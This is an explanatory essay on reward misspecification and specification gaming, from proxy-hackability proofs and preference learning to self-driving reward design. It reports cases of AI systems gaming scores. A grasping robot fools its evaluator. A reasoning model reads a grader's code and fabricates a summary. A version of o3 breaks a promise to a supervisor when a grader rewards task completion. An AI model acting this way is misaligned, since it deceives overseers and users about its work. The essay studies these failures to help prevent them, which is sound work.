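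In the other version, the person can change the score at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Each time, the person scores whatever would currently add most to utility for the resources it uses. At two hours of teaching and eight of preparation, another hour of teaching would add about 8 to utility and another hour of preparation about 2, so the person scores teaching. The two gains become equal at five hours each, which is the best possible timetable, and the person switches the robot off there.

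For this to work, the robot must not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in score, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the person's ability to change the score. The proof therefore requires that the robot not act faster than people can correct it, which was Wiener's concern. Even then, somebody has to notice that preparation matters, which the original designer did not.

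### When can nobody game a proxy?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is unhackable, and therefore safe however hard a machine optimises it. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner.

If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning it to cleaning both other rooms, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, no set of clean rooms earns more reward than a set the owner strictly prefers. So an incomplete proxy can be unhackable, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

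Suppose the robot can also clean a room on only some days. One policy cleans the attic on 40 per cent of days and the kitchen every day, earning an average proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 1.4. Another cleans the attic on half the days and never cleans the kitchen, earning 0.5 on both. Switching to the second policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the previously safe proxy is now hackable.

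Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a machine may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the machine takes each action in each situation. If two such sums differ in their relative weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible, because small changes are still available among them.

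The conclusion is different when the list of permitted policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. The cleaning robot, with its all-or-nothing choices, is an example. But the proof shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who can't write down the true reward may have no way to find it.

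The main result sounds more alarming than it is, because the standard for calling a proxy unhackable is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if the loss is minute and no training method would ever find the pair. The definition of hackability also covers behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. In the paper's example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which the proxy would rank below washing dishes, but nobody needs to worry that the robot will do this by chance. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also assume a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

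*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what most people would call a failure. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the behaviour people already have. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it fully leaves people worse off than the reference policy did. On this definition, the tutor's score is hackable when preparation can fall to zero, because the value drops from 16 to 0. With the three-hour rule it isn't hackable, because the value ends at 21, although the value still falls if a program goes from five hours of teaching to seven.

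### Errors that do little harm

The difference between the two definitions matters because not every error in a score is dangerous. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its value is wrong for every outcome, but optimising it does no harm because it still ranks the outcomes correctly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that true reward inevitably declines under aggressive optimisation of a proxy. That proof must assume something about the error, because the claim is false for Wahi's proxy. Wahi also reports work that found four ways true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

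Whether training reaches an error in the reward matters more than the error's size. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which makes answers more likely when their reward is above average. They prove that a wrong reward for an answer has almost no effect if the model hardly ever gives that answer at the start of training. But their proof requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run is not guaranteed to be harmless in a long one.

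Some reward errors even help training. Suppose a model often gives partly correct answers to a problem but seldom gives fully correct ones. An accurate reward gives the partly correct answers some credit, and because they are already common, training can make them even more common. Shang and colleagues prove that progress can then stall for an arbitrarily long time. A reward that wrongly treats those answers as worthless steers the model away from them, and it may reach the fully correct ones sooner. The proofs assume a much simplified model with one prompt and perfectly measured gradients, but some experiments on real language models supported the practical lessons.

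A designer who suspects that a score will eventually mislead can also stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a stopping rule that prevented the decline in every case, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The tutor's timetable has the same problem. Five hours is the right place to stop, but a designer who doesn't know the value of preparation can't tell, and a cautious one may stop at three.

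### Does the harm need a strategy?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, accept that the value alignment problem exists but object to how researchers define it. They imagine a company that releases millions of self-driving cars and lets them keep learning on the road, with rewards for avoiding accidents, keeping close to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the puzzled passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit. They still score highly because the company didn't include a reward for carrying people.

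Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to the usual definition of alignment. As they reconstruct it, an objective is aligned only if optimising it leads to a future that people would judge acceptable. Suppose self-driving cars work perfectly, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. The cars would fail this test. So would the combustion engine, and so would cattle farming, since cows produce methane. A definition that makes all technology unsafe, they argue, is no use to anyone deciding what to build.

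They propose separating strategic misalignment, in which the learner changes the world while optimising its reward, from agnostic misalignment, in which the world changes only afterwards, as a side effect of using the finished product. To make this distinction exact, they introduce a buffered environment, essentially a simulator between the learner and the world. A learner counts as non-strategic if it learns in the simulator and its final policy behaves acceptably there. They class any harm the policy later does outside the simulator as either a "butterfly effect" or malicious use, and regard neither as an AI problem.

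They then prove two results. The first is that learning from data, such as training a program on labelled photographs, is non-strategic. The program's guesses don't affect which photograph comes next, so the training set stays the same whatever the program learns.

The second concerns reinforcement learning in a simulator, and it assumes that a person can tell whether a simulated episode is acceptable by watching it. If the person watches enough random episodes and approves them all, the policy is probably safe in the simulator. The number needed is log(1/ν) ÷ δ, where δ is the acceptable rate of bad episodes and ν is the chance of being fooled. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one episode in a hundred is bad, the person must watch about 300. For one in a million, the number is about three million.

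Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that a person watching simulated episodes can miss harmful behaviour. They describe a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually making them less intelligent. The simulator does not record intelligence, so a person watching the episodes would approve them. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning in a simulator is safe only where this check is reliable, and that reinforcement learning in the real world is not safe without further research.

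They are right that a definition needs a boundary. Telling the engineers of a driving system that their objective is misaligned because it will put people out of work is not much help when no change to how the car drives would prevent that. But the boundary they draw depends on where and when the learning happened, which is a poor guide to whether the objective was at fault.

The word "strategic" is misleading here, because it covers harm that involves no planning, so long as the machine learns by acting in the world. The scheduling program has no strategy in the ordinary sense. It just adds an hour of teaching and checks whether the score went up. But if it does this with a real tutor's week, it changes the world while it optimises, so its harm counts as strategic.

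The gap is in learning from data. The proof works for any measure of error, because it uses only the fact that the program's guesses don't alter the training set. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong and trains a pedestrian detector to be mistaken as often as possible. Under the theorem this is non-strategic learning, and when a car fitted with the detector runs somebody over, the death counts as a butterfly effect or malicious use, even though the detector was clearly given the wrong objective.

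Recommendation systems are a more realistic case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put binge viewing on Netflix in the agnostic class, along with methane from cows, because the system learned from viewing records that predated the habit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a very similar system as their main example of an incomplete objective. It might be more useful to ask whether a different score would have prevented the harm. It would not have kept the drivers employed, but it may well stop a feed from neglecting its readers' well-being, and in that case the designers can do something about it.

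The first theorem also assumes that the examples come from a fixed source that the learner does not affect. This is true of one round of training on old records. But a company that retrains its feed every night on the previous day's clicks is using records that the feed helped produce. Over many nights, the system can change what its readers click on and then learn from the change, even though each night's training counts as safe on its own.

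## Does learning the objective from people solve the problem?

In most of the failures described so far, somebody chose a score that turned out to measure the wrong thing. The Lego arm that flipped its block over is one well-known case. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described another, in which a program played a boat-racing game for points. A boat that races well usually collects points along the way, but this one went in a loop collecting them and didn't win the race.

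Most people can recognise a stacked block or a won race, even if they would struggle to define it in numbers. So instead of relying on hand-written scores, a machine could perhaps work out the objective from what people write, how they act, or which of two results they prefer. Researchers have tried all three.

### Treating the written score as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) keep the hand-written reward but change how the robot uses it. The robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. They compare this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

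In the main example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, keeping off the grass where it can. She expects it to meet only lawns and dirt paths, and her reward works well on maps of those. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. The reward for crossing it is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that maximizes her reward as written may drive straight in.

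Inverse reward design starts with a range of candidates for what Alice really wants. For each candidate, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to write the reward she did. The calculation assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they are thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward a robot would earn by following the written reward on Alice's own maps, and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate, given what Alice wrote. Alice's maps contain no lava, so a candidate that penalises lava has the same V as one that ignores it, and what she wrote is no evidence for either.

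The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the target is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 9 steps and avoids it. Three candidate objectives remain, all equally likely, in which the lava square is worth −100, 0 or +100 points.

| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
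|---|---|---|
| −100 | −85 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +100 | 115 | 11 |
| Average of the three | 15 | 11 |
| Worst of the three | −85 | 11 |

A robot that maximised average reward would drive into the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot pick the route whose worst case is best, which is the detour.

They tested the method on simulated grid maps, with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in the test. The cautious robot it produced avoided lava much better than a robot that took the reward literally. Another test was modelled on the boat race, where points and winning had gone together when the designers chose the score. The robot had two sensors whose readings matched on every training map, but some squares on the test map registered as target on one sensor and grass on the other. The literal robot could end up on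 those squares, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors registered. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could easily label some of the lava as target. The cautious robot did worse because its candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw sensor readings, which could not easily match a reward based on labels.

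As the table also shows, the worst-case rule would make the robot miss the strange square even if it were worth +100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest that a better robot would use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes another way to get more evidence from the designer, who writes a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then looks for a true reward that would explain them all. This might help with a self-driving car whose designers had only clear weather in mind when they wrote its reward.

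Inverse reward design probably wouldn't have helped the Lego arm, though. The method assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the setting it was meant for, and the arm flipped its block in that setting. The method would have treated the flip as evidence of what the researchers wanted. It is better suited to rewards that work where the designer tested them and fail somewhere new.

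### A game in which only the person knows the score

A robot can also learn from what people do, through inverse reinforcement learning. The program watches somebody act, assumes the person is acting well, and infers a reward function that would explain the actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to align a robot. First, a robot that infers that people want coffee in the morning, and adopts their reward function as its own, would try to get coffee for itself rather than for them. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

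Their alternative is a game with two players, a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the same reward, and each can see what the other does. The robot always aims to maximize this reward, so it has to learn what the person values. Neither player gets a separate reward for teaching or learning, but both benefit when the robot learns quickly.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. First the person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

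Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone thinking only of the first turn would make two staples. A robot that expected this would infer that θ was somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second.

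The same reasoning gives the best plan for any θ. Making two staples, followed by 90 more from the robot, is worth 92 × (1 − θ). Making one of each, followed by 50 of each from the robot, is worth 51. The two plans are equally good when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. Designers of robots that learn by watching should therefore expect people to do the task less efficiently than they could, because they are trying to teach the robot.

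Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited other good areas, and the robot then did better on every measure. The experiment shows how people could teach such a robot, but a program generated both kinds of demonstration, so it doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

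Real people would be harder to learn from than the person in the theory, who knows the reward function exactly and whose reward function stays the same. The best pair of strategies also requires somebody to program both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger games, including a cooking task in which the person sometimes waits because picking an ingredient might confuse the robot about the recipe. But according to the paper, researchers were still far from solving value alignment in the real world.

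The approach still directly answers Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would give the machine no specific purpose and would try to build it so that it provably converges on the right one.

### Choosing between two clips

Language model developers now widely use a method that asks much less of people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short video clips of an agent and choose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the agent's reward. Three processes ran side by side:

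- The agent acted, and training adjusted its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
- The program selected pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose between them, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
- Further training adjusted the reward model to fit all the choices made so far.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

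e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal total rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises that to about 88 per cent. Training changes the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Chess ratings are similar, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answered at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

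The people in these experiments were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. A typical choice took them three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices. Making the choices took one person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. In a driving game, they trained an agent to keep level with other cars, although the game gives points for overtaking them.

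This method could plausibly have prevented the Lego failure, since a person who saw a flipped block next to a stacked one would choose the stack. It is less certain to have prevented the boat failure, because a person may find it hard to tell from two seconds of video that a boat is going in circles. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to give feedback throughout training, or the agent could exploit weaknesses in the reward model, much as other agents exploit a hand-written score.

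### The hand in front of the camera

One robot, trained to grasp an object, learned to fool the person judging its attempts on video. It held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The person preferred these clips, the reward model learned that preference, and training made the behaviour more common.

The reward model correctly predicted what the person would choose. But the person was comparing images from a single camera and could not see how far the hand was from the object, so could not tell grasping from hovering. More comparisons of the same kind would only have strengthened the error. The detector at Chalmers had a similar limitation, since it could not distinguish lift from a solid support.

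The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This solved the problem, but it was another manual fix, and somebody had to notice the trick first. OpenAI concluded that the algorithm could only be as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

Human judgement still captures much more of what designers want than the height of a block's bottom face does. Nobody had to define a backflip, and people can reject a strange result that no designer had foreseen. But the agent learns from how its behaviour looks to the evaluator, which is a proxy for what it actually does.

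### Can a model understand a request and still game it?

Language models have an advantage over all these robots. A typical chatbot can explain that stacking a block means putting it on top of another, and that a person who asks for a high-protein dinner would not want to eat the cat. Users therefore shouldn't need to list every exception, as Midas would have had to, and many mistakes that come from taking instructions too literally should disappear.

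But a model that can tell what a person wants won't necessarily do it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers would not want.

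In one setting, the model worked in customer service and had to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often with an angry customer than with a friendly one. In another, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty, and an automatic check tested only for an answer in the right format. In a third, the model had a sales quota that it could not reach by recording valid sales.

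Every frontier model tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and two Claude models from Anthropic did so least often. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the code for the automatic check, and made up a summary in the required format, even though it probably understood what it had been asked to do.

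Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so its rates are a poor guide to today's systems, but its findings about training are more useful. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first one reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model's rate of gaming was higher in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 per cent of attempts to 13.2 would count as 32 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because so much of this training consists of coding problems.

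Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before the extra training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gaming came from tricks that had earned reward in training and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

All six models tested gamed the score more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. This suggests that gaming is not just a hasty error, which more time to think should reduce. However, the two Claude models gamed the score at least as often with no reasoning as with any level of reasoning effort.

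When the researchers told the models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, the rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but less in two of the coding settings. Letting the models skip an impossible task also worked well in the setting with the empty file, where no model then gamed the score more than 7 per cent of the time. Being able to follow such instructions is an advantage of language models, as nobody could have told the Chalmers robot to stop standing on its wing tips. But the instructions against exploits named each one, which users can do only for exploits they have foreseen.

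It is also debatable whether every case in the study counts as gaming. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt told the model that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that chose this answer might have taken the remark as an instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely used the exploit. This is a reasonable defence of the study as a whole, though the multiple-choice setting produced some of the highest rates of exploit use.

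### When the score is right and the learned aim is wrong

The failures described so far depend on a flaw in the score or in the people who provide it, but agents can also learn the wrong thing from a correct score. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin (recounted in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

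Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was for exactly what the researchers wanted, but in training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions and earned the same reward. The difference matters only when somebody moves the coin. Similarly, a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, a clue that would be useless or misleading elsewhere.

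The flying robot doesn't illustrate this failure. Its score went up when it stood on its wing tips, so a better scoring rule would have removed the incentive to do that. The coin game's scoring rule needs no correction, because it gives an agent no reward for running past the coin. The program at Chalmers also evolved a fixed sequence of wing movements for a single test bench, so it had no general goal that could turn out to be wrong in a new environment.

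The usual remedy is to change the training situations. If the coin appears in a different place in each level, running to the right is no longer enough to earn the reward, and training favours agents that look for the coin. But a better way of learning the score from people would not help, because even a perfect reward model determines only which behaviour earns reward. Several different aims can produce that behaviour, and the agent may learn any of them.

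### Models that side with the grader

For a language model, one such aim is to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such examples suggest that a model may follow the grader's criteria over the user's request, but they measure this tendency poorly, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test and answer accordingly. A model can also act on what it expects the grader to reward without mentioning the grader.

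*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way round this. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one style of code while users or developers preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style. If the first copy used it 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, for example, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 points. Both copies had read about both styles, so familiarity could not easily explain the difference.

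They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, or between either of them and a fictional EU regulation.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, or the reverse.

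| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when the graders in its documents rewarded honesty, more often than the earlier version did. But its honesty depended heavily on what the grader would reward, so a developer who tested it only with graders that rewarded honesty would have been reassured for the wrong reason.

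Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known tendencies. An open model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. A second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, changed much less. The researchers also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks the method correctly identified which was which.

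The results concern unreleased versions of an older model, and other models may not show the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. The attempt was a course project on a different model, so it does little to undermine the findings about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

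Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did find more gaming in an Olmo 3 model after reinforcement learning, though the increase was the smallest of the four they reported. The two findings are compatible. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

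### Why such habits spread

Researchers have begun to predict which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, which in its basic form is

change in a behaviour's share = c × share × (its reward − the average reward)

where c depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of answers therefore spreads at a tenth of the speed of one that appears in 10 per cent and has the same advantage in reward. This is close to how good gaits spread in an evolutionary algorithm, where the computer copies the high scorers.

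The model's developers fitted the constant on a single training run. They then used measurements from the start of training to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual rises. They could also predict whether a fault would spread or die out under different reward functions, and used these predictions to choose filters and changes to the reward. The faults they mention are mild, such as unnecessary formatting. Still, this is better than repairing a score after the damage is done, provided somebody has already identified the fault to measure.

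Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. They want to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address those pressures.

One such pressure may come from variety in the training. *Physics of RL* analyzes a much simplified model and presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

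Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 training episodes. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in every episode. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick, any one trick can earn reward in only 100 episodes, but working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000.

Varying the training environments is also the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation. It works in the coin example because running to the right fails as soon as the coin moves. It may not work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get a high reward in every new environment, so training does not push it to change its aim. If developers penalise a particular kind of misbehaviour, the model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour.

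Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training as well as in the finished model. By the end of training, a model that does well on a test of honesty may be honest, or it may have learned that such tests reward honest answers.

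## What goes wrong when a car is given an objective?

People disagree about what good driving is, whereas everybody can see that a flipped Lego block is not a stack. A driving system (the software and sensors that drive a car without a human driver) has to get its passengers to their destination, avoid crashes, give a comfortable ride and obey the law. It should also be considerate, for instance by letting a bus pull out. These aims often conflict. Leaving smaller gaps gets the car there sooner but makes a crash more likely. Braking gently gives a smoother ride but sometimes won't stop the car in time.

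*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) examines the rewards that researchers have used to train cars, mostly in simulation. It sorts the reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no separate category for courtesy. It found no industry standard for any of them.

Many of the measures were crude. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a car loses as many points for scraping a bollard as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. This makes the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second 67 times the penalty at 1 metre per second. Designers often measure progress by speed, which also rewards a car for driving fast away from its destination. Nine of the reviewed papers left out comfort. Two others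 penalised hard braking, which could discourage a car from braking when it has to.

### Adding up the aims

Designers who have a good measure of each aim still have to combine the measures. Suppose a delivery van has stopped half in the car's lane. The car can wait, go round slowly by crossing the centre line, or squeeze past quickly without leaving its lane. The table gives invented penalties for each choice.

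| Choice | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Law | Plain sum | Sum with safety × 3 | Sum with safety × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Go round slowly | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −7 | −9 | −11 |
| Squeeze past | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −6 | −14 | −22 |

With a plain sum, the car squeezes past the van. If safety counts three times as much, it goes round, and if five times as much, it waits for the van's driver to come back. Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed used a plain sum, and in many of the others the researchers tuned the weights by hand. The right weights may also depend on where the car is. A safety weight that works well on a motorway could be far too low outside a school, but none of the reviewed papers adjusted the reward to the car's surroundings.

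A strict order of priority removes the need for weights. The car compares its choices on safety first and considers the next aim only to break a tie, so here it would wait. But a car that always put safety first would never leave its parking space, because the risk of a crash rises as soon as it moves. One system in the review gives each aim a threshold, so that once a choice is safe enough, the software moves on to the next aim. This is more sensible, but the designers still have to pick the thresholds by hand, much as they would weights.

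### How many crashes does a reward function allow?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, drew up eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward function. Four of them look for definite flaws:

- The reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of measuring results.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order from the one that people would agree on.
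- It tolerates a higher risk of crashing than people do.
- Trained cars have found a loophole, such as driving in circles to keep collecting points for progress.

The other four cover warning signs: an aim the reward leaves out, an outcome it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and a published description too incomplete for others to examine.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. In 13 of the 19, the reward encouraged a particular way of driving. One reward, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Good drivers do change lanes sparingly, but a car that does so may still drive badly.

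The researchers used the reward functions to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from a racing video game, so it is hardly fair to criticize it for this, but another was for driving through a city roundabout. At the best speed, the car gained 5 points every tenth of a second. It lost only 10 points for a collision, the amount it gained in a fifth of a second. The researchers estimated that the trip with the crash scored about 600 and the parked car scored −50.

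The remaining two reward functions gave the parked car the higher score. Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two are equal when

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One of these reward functions was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for getting across. The researchers assumed that a successful crossing took 4 seconds, that a crash happened halfway, and that a parked car sat there until the 20-second time limit. The scores are then:

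- success: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- crash: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- parked: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

Putting these into the equation gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly 5.06 successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half-crossing before the crash makes 5.56 crossings of about 20 metres each, so the car travels about 110 metres per crash. A car that crashed every 150 metres would therefore score better than one that stayed parked.

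Knox and colleagues compared the results with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than those drivers. Under the most cautious reward function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still have been acceptable. A designer could fix the intersection reward by raising the collision penalty, but to allow only one crash every 2,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

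These reward functions trained research prototypes, not the robotaxis that now carry passengers. A low penalty for crashing can also have a practical purpose, because a car that is penalized too heavily early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, or starting with a car that already drives fairly well. Both approaches require the designers to know the proper level.

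All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and removed them. But the reward may fit only the situations the designers observed, as with patches to a flying robot's score.

Some aims are hard to measure even in principle. An obvious measure of progress, for example, is the share of the route that the car completes. But a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on this measure as one that cancels half its rides and completes the rest, and Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second.

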